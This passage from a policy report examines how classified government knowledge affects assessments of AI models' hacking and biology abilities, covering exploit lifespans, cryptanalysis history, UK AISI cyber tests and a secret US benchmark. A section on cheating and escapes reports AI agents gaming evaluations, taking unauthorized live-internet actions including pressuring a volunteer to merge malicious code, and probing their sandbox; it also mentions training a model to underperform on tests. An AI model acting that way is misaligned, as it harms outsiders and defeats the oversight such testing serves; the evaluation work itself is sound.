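Government testers have played a smaller public part in these verdicts than Anthropic's own staff and contractors. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on biology red teaming with the Commerce Department's center, then called CAISI. In the summaries of its Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards, the company cited outside testing to support its verdicts on automated AI research but not its verdicts on biology. The Mythos 5.2 card covers UK AISI's testing in the chapter on alignment, which concerns the model's own conduct.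 Government testers may have done more on biology in private.

### Would these tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but he expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wanted Anthropic to say what number would have crossed the threshold.

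Figures from the earlier Mythos Preview trial help explain why steady scores might hide a jump. *Section 2* reports that participants averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Suppose any critical failure ruins the work and failures occur independently. With an average of *m* failures, the chance of having none is *e*⁻ᵐ.

| Average critical failures | Chance of none |
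|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.14% |
| 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

On these assumptions, the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 makes a flawless protocol ten times as likely, but still rare. Another improvement of the same size would lower the average to 2 and raise the chance of a flawless protocol to about one in seven. An assessor who tracked only the average would see two equal improvements. The real numbers could be quite different, since mistakes tend to cluster and a user may catch some of them.

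A developer could prepare for this by reporting the share of attempts with no fatal error alongside the average, and by deciding before the test what share would change its verdict. With 16 participants, the estimate would be rough. If the true share were one in seven, there would be about an 8% chance that every attempt in the test contained a fatal error. The graders would also have to know which errors are fatal.

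## What intelligence agencies know about hacking that open researchers do not

Researchers outside government know much more about hacking than about nuclear weapons or the later stages of a biological attack, because companies, universities and hobbyists study the same software that spies and criminals attack. Intelligence agencies still keep four kinds of cyber knowledge secret: unpublished software flaws, methods for staying hidden in a target's systems, details of how defended systems are built, and ways of breaking codes. An assessor needs some of these more than others.

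### Which secrets an assessor needs

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in. An agency with a good zero-day can enter computers whose owners have installed every update. An assessor doesn't need the agency's list of zero-days to find out whether a model can discover flaws, because she can run the model's exploits against current software on a test machine. Secret flaws would be useful mainly as test questions, because the answers can't be in a model's training data.

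An intelligence service may want to stay in a network for years after breaking in, so its hackers learn what security products detect and how to remove their traces. An assessor can test whether a model's intrusion evades commercial detection software, but can't easily tell whether it would also go unnoticed by the people who guard a military network.

She also needs to know how closely her practice network resembles a real target. Agencies spy on foreign systems and defend their own, so they learn how both are built. A model that takes over a practice network might fail in a power station where someone is watching for intruders, or it might do better there because the equipment is old. Knowledge of real targets is probably the secret knowledge that matters most for judging whether a test result would carry over. Some of it is available without a clearance, since a power company can describe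 its own control room.

In cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, a mathematician can check a proposed attack without knowing any secrets, but can't find out whether a foreign government has been using it for years.

| Secret | What it could change in an assessment | Open substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished flaws | Estimate of what a state can already break into | New flaws found by the model, confirmed by running the attack |
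| Staying hidden | Estimate of how long an intrusion would last | Commercial detection tools and people who investigate break-ins |
| Defended systems | Whether success in practice would carry over to a real target | Owners of similar systems |
| Cryptanalysis | Estimate of which codes a state can already break | None for the estimate, though mathematicians can check an attack |

Classified knowledge about software flaws and codes mostly affects the baseline, which is what was already possible without the model. An assessor can see that a model has found a way into a popular phone, but only an intelligence agency knows whether the agency already had ten others.

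### How long a flaw stays secret

How often other people find the same flaws is one measure of the agencies' lead. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a research group that RAND calls BUSBY. According to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*, the group had supplied exploits to nation-state actors, and many of its members had worked for them. Its collection may therefore resemble an agency's.

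Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock in a year, and less than 1% in 90 days. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

Herr, Schneier and Morris gave a higher estimate that July in *Taking Stock* (2017). They counted cases in which separate people reported the same flaw, and concluded that others rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Herr and colleagues revised the estimate in October because many of the duplicate reports for Google's Chrome browser had come from automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. The revised rate was 12.7% across more than 2,600 flaws, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These are overall rates for each dataset, so they aren't directly comparable with RAND's yearly rate.

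If others find a constant share *r* of the flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Found by others each year | Still secret after one year | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |

An agency that stockpiled 100 flaws would have 84 left after three years at RAND's rate, and 51 at the highest rate in the original range from Herr and colleagues.

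Even on RAND's own data, 84% is probably too high for the share of exploits that last three years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, so at most 75% could have lasted three years. An average life of 6.9 years with a constant rate of loss would leave about 65% at that point. The yearly loss rate is lower than these lifespans imply, partly because it is a median over periods that varied a lot, and perhaps because the two measures count different ways for a flaw to become public.

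People in the trade have also reported much shorter lifespans for exploits. Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells them, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three. Ablon and Bogart similarly found that exploits BUSBY had bought from outside suppliers lasted 1.4 years on average.

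None of these figures shows how often two intelligence agencies hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry about enemies who find flaws and keep them secret. The records that Herr and colleagues used would not include those secret discoveries either. Their count of duplicate reports may also overstate the overlap with an agency's stock. As they note, an intelligence organization can combine several hard-to-use flaws into a working exploit, so it may keep flaws that others would ignore.

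The RAND study is more useful for setting a baseline. Once BUSBY's researchers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. A model that cut the 22 days to one would save such an attacker three weeks on something they could already do. The uplift would be much greater for people who could neither build an exploit nor afford one, and an assessor can estimate that uplift without seeing any secret stockpile of exploits.

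### What AI has done to these rates

More people can now search for flaws, and they can search faster. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws and which types they discover. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that exploitations had grown by almost 100% by Google's count.

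Faster searching should make it harder to keep a flaw secret, but only if different searches find the same flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November study in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 examine three widely used pieces of software. After removing repeats and false alarms, Echo had 121 possible flaws. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

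By these counts, when one model found a flaw, any given other model had about a 16% chance of finding it too. That looks close to the old yearly rates, but it comes from a single hunt that cost $22 to $303 per model. If ten hunts each had an independent 16% chance of finding a given flaw, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Real hunts aren't independent, because each model tends to keep missing the same things, and the flaws an agency keeps may be harder to find than these.

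Two benchmarks from earlier in the year also suggest that repetition matters. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models files containing flaws that earlier AI systems had found. The models found most of the flaws again, but not in any single run. Repeated scans helped most consistently, and using several models helped further. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none.

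These studies don't give a new yearly rate for stocks of secret flaws, but they make RAND's 5.7% a poor guess for software that many people now scan with AI. At a hypothetical rate of 50%, only one flaw in eight would remain secret after three years.

RAND estimated that one American cyber weapons program would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about how long flaws last. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes that possibility. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that AI will discover so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for its own operations.

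AI can also find a flaw from a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found an exploit before the public fix came out because he knew "roughly what it was about". Cyber agencies and software companies may now have to adopt something like the Energy Department's no-comment policy and keep quiet about a flaw's existence as well as its details.

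So far, finding flaws has been easier than exploiting them. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported in July that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. In May, The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* had described criminals who apparently used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a mass attack, which Google stopped. An assessor who counted only the flaws a model finds would therefore overestimate the immediate harm, but the gap between discovery and exploitation may not last.

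### What outsiders learned from captured tools

Outsiders have occasionally obtained and analyzed elite hackers' tools. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that security researchers have linked to the NSA. The releases continued into 2017 and included exploits for Microsoft Windows, one of the most closely studied programs in the world. Microsoft had fixed the main flaws a month before the most damaging release, but many users had not installed the update. In May 2017, attackers whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean used one of the exploits in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.

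WannaCry accidentally demonstrated uplift. The attackers caused worldwide damage with a flaw that was no longer secret, and they didn't have to do the years of work behind the exploit. An assessor who checks only whether a model can find zero-days would miss the great harm it can do by helping people use published flaws against organizations that are slow to patch.

The leak also allowed a rough check on the rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues noted that others had already found one of its five serious flaws in use, a rate of 20%. They advised skepticism because nobody outside the NSA knew what part of its stock had leaked. The sample is also so small that it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

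Some of the leaked tools checked whether other hackers were already on the same computer. In 2018, Hungarian researchers found that these tools could recognize traces of about 45 hacking groups, including some not publicly known before. This was both intelligence about other attackers and a way to stay hidden, and testing an AI model would not have produced it.

In a second case, Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found an exploit on a Saudi activist's phone and named it FORCEDENTRY. The Israeli spyware company NSO Group had used it to infect Apple devices through iMessage without the victim clicking on anything. Citizen Lab believed it had been in use since at least February 2021, about seven months before Apple received the code and announced the flaw that September.

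Citizen Lab shared a sample of the exploit with Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days. Beer and Groß (2021), two of the team's researchers, called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. The attackers had disguised a malicious file as a harmless image and built a makeshift computer inside the phone's image software. Gizmodo quotes the researchers' conclusion that NSO's abilities rivaled those "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states".

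That finding raises the estimate of what attackers who can pay could do without AI. A government without skilled hackers could buy access to an exploit as good as a leading agency's, so a model that offered the same ability would help that government less than an assessor might think. The assessor could have learned this from public sources, but only because the attackers got caught.

Outsiders can't tell how many exploits have gone undetected. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count of zero-days used in 2025 may be incomplete, and every flaw it counted already has a fix. Methods for staying hidden are especially likely to be missing from public evidence, because the best ones leave little for researchers to find.

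### When secret cryptographers were ahead

The agencies' lead is easiest to measure in cryptography, where some secret discoveries and their public counterparts have known dates.

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an equivalent of Williamson's idea in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, a method much like Cocks's, in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

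The second case concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed in the 1970s and the American government adopted for unclassified data. The NSA had reviewed the design, and critics suspected it of planting a weakness because the designers would not explain some of their choices. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a code scrambles pairs of similar messages. It worked well on several codes but surprisingly badly on DES. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known of the method by 1974, had built DES to resist it, and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

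| Discovery | Secret date | Public date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years |

If an assessor in 1980 had tested a machine that could invent differential cryptanalysis, she would have concluded from the open literature that it gave any attacker a new ability. The NSA would have known that the method offered nothing new to the United States, and perhaps little to some other governments. It would also have known that DES was safe against the method while other ciphers were not.

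Intelligence agencies were not always ahead of open researchers. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published a different method that breaks DES with about a sixteenth as many messages, which suggests that the designers of DES either didn't know of it or didn't guard against it. The GCHQ mathematicians also seem to have missed digital signatures, one of the most valuable uses of their own discovery.

A later case suggests a smaller lead. Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012 and generally attribute to a government, forged a Microsoft certificate by attacking MD5, an old hash function. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, found that the attack was an unpublished variant, but academics had publicly demonstrated a similar one several years earlier. We know only about leads that governments disclosed or lost control of, so these cases can't establish how large the lead is today.

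### The December 2026 discovery

In December 2026, intelligence agencies received an important cryptographic discovery from private companies. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5 that each, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in some of the codes that secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses come from the mathematics behind the codes, so they were there from the start. The companies promptly reported them to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

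The public first heard about the discovery from the government, when the NSA warned on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the agency also wanted these operators to be able to switch codes quickly.

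Many people confused the warning with research Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum codes. The research described a theoretical quantum attack on standards meant to replace today's encryption. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, saw no threat to those standards. In their joint statement, the companies say the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the American post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

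Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the best outside confirmation. He told journalists on December 3 that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected codes or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery.

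| | What they knew | What they may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | The weaknesses, when they found them and how their models did it | Whether any government had found them first, and which secret networks they affect |
| The US government | Which of its networks use the affected codes, and its own secret cryptanalysis | The weaknesses themselves, until the companies reported them |
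| The NCSC | What its American partner passed on, and how British systems use the codes | The discovery, until the classified report |
| The public | That the weaknesses exist and affect codes now in use | Which codes, how serious the weaknesses are and how an attack would work |

If Whitehouse's "new" means new to everyone, AI companies found weaknesses that the mathematicians at GCHQ and the NSA had missed, and an answer key based on the agencies' past work would not have contained them. But he could speak with confidence only about what the NCSC knew. The NSA might have found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret even from GCHQ. The NSA's silence is little evidence against this, since GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than twenty years.

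Government knowledge was more clearly useful for judging the consequences. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". He also estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Outsiders have to take his word about criminals because that judgment depends on details they can't see, whereas any cryptographer could check the argument in the lattice papers for mistakes.

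The companies' lead may be short. They do not say in their statement whether they found the same weaknesses, but two separate successes in recent months suggest that a third laboratory with a similar model could find some of them too. The companies note that there are also laboratories outside America. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Even so, a foreign team now knows that AI models can find such weaknesses in codes now in use, and Madhavapeddy's agents may have needed less of a hint than that.

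Cryptography has no born-secret rule, so the companies appear to have withheld these details by choice. An assessor estimating the uplift from their models would still want to know whether Russia, China or the United States could already break the same codes. Only intelligence agencies might know, and they would have strong reasons not to tell her.

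## Testing a model for cyberattack ability: open tests and the classified US benchmark

In 2026, UK AISI and the Commerce Department's center published several tests of how well AI models can hack. Meanwhile, American security agencies were working on a classified test of the same ability.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness. The model has to exploit the weakness to find the flag. Marking takes no expert judgment because the answer either matches the flag or doesn't. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a finished program does.

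Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute also estimates how long a task can be before models become unreliable. It measures length by the time a human expert would need, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. Its February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded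 the faster trend.

The test was almost too easy for those two models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. UK AISI limited each of these attempts to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a maximum task length.

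### Flaws in real software

Testers can also use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws from 2024 or later in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The tester gives the model a flaw and measures how far the model gets toward an attack. Making the program crash is an early stage, and running the attacker's own code is the last and most serious.

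In July 2026 the British and American testers ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3 never reached the benchmark's last stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

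ExploitBench and the flaws it uses are public. A model's training data may have included information about some of these flaws, so part of its score could come from memory. Testers can avoid this by asking the model to find new flaws, but then people have to check its findings. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a benchmark paper on CyberGym in which manual review of 759 crashes confirmed only nine zero-days, although several crashes can come from the same flaw.

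### Simulated company networks

A real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or days, so UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model being tested starts with access to the network and tries to take it over completely, which takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
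|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

Small improvements at each step make a large difference over an attack this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96% chance of completing each one to finish the attack three times in ten, and a 98% chance to finish six times in ten. Luck could also explain part of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, because three successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

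The later version, which has the same name as the first, also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed, but it got stuck among ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. An assessor reassured by that failure would soon have been wrong about the later version.

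These networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have no human defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a way through. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add monitoring and active defenses to the tests.

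### Cheating and escapes

Models sometimes solve a test in an unintended way. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a flag through a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, so testers need to read records of what it did as well as count flags.

Some shortcuts affect people outside the test. According to the incident paper that Willison quotes, UK AISI made 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between July 25 and 28 and found 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorized action on the live internet. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the 19 cases came from 10 of the attempts. In the worst case, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 created fake online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. He refused, and the institute found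 no resulting harm. It has since changed the security of its test environment.

Cutting off the model's internet access avoids such incidents but makes the test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. A classified test has the same problem.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the cyber testing order mentioned earlier, on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers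 and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses. The public may have to wait longer than these partners for access.

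The section doesn't authorize a mandatory license or approval before a developer releases a model. Developers can also refuse access to their models, but they have no say in whether the NSA designates them. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray adds in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually does for federal standards.

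The order attaches no penalty to the label, but the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration forced Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, following a dispute over a reported way to bypass their safeguards. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration used export controls, then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned. Developers would probably keep this in mind when deciding whether to join a voluntary program.

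The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. The order does not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. The government could also miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

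### The framework finished in August

A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1 (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is unclassified, but the administration has kept it from the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

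On August 4, officials went over the framework with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Those details probably include how the government protects a developer's secrets while it has the model, because the order requires rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

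The White House told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Early access might be more useful for these models because the developer can't take the weights back if a test later finds a danger, though it might also be less useful because nobody can restrict the models to trusted partners after release. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an ability that the government secretly examines in a closed model may appear within a year in an open-weight model outside the program.

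The program may have started slowly. On August 27, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that he did not name any participating companies or say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model.

Critics then tried to get the framework published. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported on September 3 that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued federal agencies over it. Six days later, a coalition demanded its release in a letter to the president (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the administration still had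 not released it.

### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

There are two main arguments for keeping the test secret. If the government published it, foreign hackers could learn which attacks American agencies can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models on the questions, on purpose or by accident. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train a model to do badly on them.

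To keep models from training on test questions, agencies can withhold the questions without classifying them, as Scale does with DualChem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government platform that grades models on exclusive data. There is a stronger case for classifying a test that uses the NSA's own detection methods or undisclosed software flaws, because those are valuable secrets even when no AI model is involved.

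The argument for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. Officials could say, for example, that they look closely at any model that completes "The Last Ones" in half its attempts, without revealing anything about American defenses. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests a compromise of this kind, in which red-team benchmarks stay classified but developers can use a public measure of computing power or ability to judge whether to expect a review. Export controls already use public measures of chip performance in this way. A published threshold would make it easier for developers to stay just below it, but a secret one may not stay secret for long. A developer that has had several models assessed could estimate it by comparing the verdicts with the models' scores on open tests.

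Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts that classification keeps adversaries from learning what the government can detect, but she objects to the lack of any outside check. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), she pointed out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. She contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. She also doubted that many foreign governments would trust an American spy agency to certify AI systems.

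The Federation of American Scientists, which objected to the NSA's director both setting the standard and applying it, also criticizes how the government chooses trusted partners. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, so a hospital or power company that the government turns down cannot tell whether the decision was fair. The group wants NIST to publish criteria and proposes outside assessors for the tests.

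UK AISI's published work shows that its tests limit tokens, include few long tasks and have no defenders, so other researchers can take these limitations into account. Few people could correct mistakes in the NSA's classified test.

### The halt to the Commerce center's reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed the Commerce center, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the new order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

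Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on June 26. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to the classified test. But he asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because outside researchers build on it and partly because it had shown American companies the weaknesses of Chinese models.

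The center was publishing again within weeks:

- On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from helping with exploits.
- On July 23 it published the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights.
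- It later published work on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. In November came the draft guide to measuring uplift.

All three models are Chinese. The halt may have been temporary, or officials may never have meant it to cover foreign models. The last separate report NIST lists on an American model is a joint test with UK AISI from late 2024, about a year and a half before the halt. Public reports on American models therefore seem to have stopped well before it.

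Some American results still appear for comparison. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers turned off the system-level safeguards of closed American models to measure their full ability. They reported that the most capable ones reached step 28.5 of "The Last Ones" on average. This shows that leading American models are well ahead of Kimi K3 at attacking such a network, but readers can't judge any single model from an average.

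UK AISI has continued to publish results for named American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Much of the public evidence about how well American models can hack therefore comes from a British agency.

### What a classified test could add

Open tests can already show that a model is capable of a long attack, but not how often the defenders of a military network would catch it. A hypothetical model with a 60% chance of completing a 32-step attack when nobody is watching would have a lower chance against defenders who might notice and stop it at any step.

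| Chance that defenders notice at each step | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The 60% figure matches the later Mythos Preview's result on "The Last Ones", but the chances of detection are invented. To estimate them for a classified network, a tester would need information about its layout, its detection tools and the people who monitor it. Whether the chance of detection is 1% or 10% could determine whether the model is a serious or a minor threat to that network.

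An agency could also test a model on the software flaws the agency has kept secret. If the model found many of them, the agency would learn that other people could soon find them too.

Like the NNSA with its nuclear tests, the agency would have to run the model in a secure environment. In April, UK AISI reported that an AI agent confined to its research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite initial countermeasures. An agent testing a copy of a classified network could learn at least as much about that network.

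### Senator Warner's account

The best-known result of a classified test became public secondhand, through Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. According to Capacity, he said before the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

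An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems in a red-team exercise, and it identified vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them that quickly, and nobody has claimed that an outsider broke into the systems.

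The two accounts describe very different abilities. If the model only listed possible flaws, people would still have to check how many were real, and in the CyberGym case that check left nine of 759 crashes. If it took control of most of the systems, it showed an ability that UK AISI could not establish from tests on an undefended practice network. Rudd may have meant the second, or Warner may have simplified what he heard. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release, which gave him a reason to choose the more dramatic description.

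Security specialists cautioned against reading too much into the story. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) treats it as an example of how AI can speed up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernize. Classified networks may include many such systems, because agencies often rely on keeping them separate from the internet. If the testers placed the model inside such a network, it would not have had to get past the separation that usually protects these systems.

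To compare this result with the open tests, an assessor would need to know how many systems the agencies tested, whether Mythos started inside them, whether it had their source code, and whether anyone was trying to stop it. The agencies could answer the last three questions without naming a system or a flaw, but they have said little on the record, and Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found.

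The NSA has since continued this kind of work. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported in August that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. These trials could show how often real defenders notice a model's attacks. The agency would have good reason to keep that rate secret, since other governments could infer from a low one that attacks by their own models might also go unnoticed.

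## Machine learning skill: the other knowledge an assessment needs

An agency could have all the relevant classified information and still reach the wrong conclusion because it tested the model badly. Good testing requires engineers who can get the most out of current models, detect cheating, account for models that recognize a test, and prevent the test from harming outsiders. Little of this knowledge is classified, but it goes out of date quickly.

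### Getting the most out of a model

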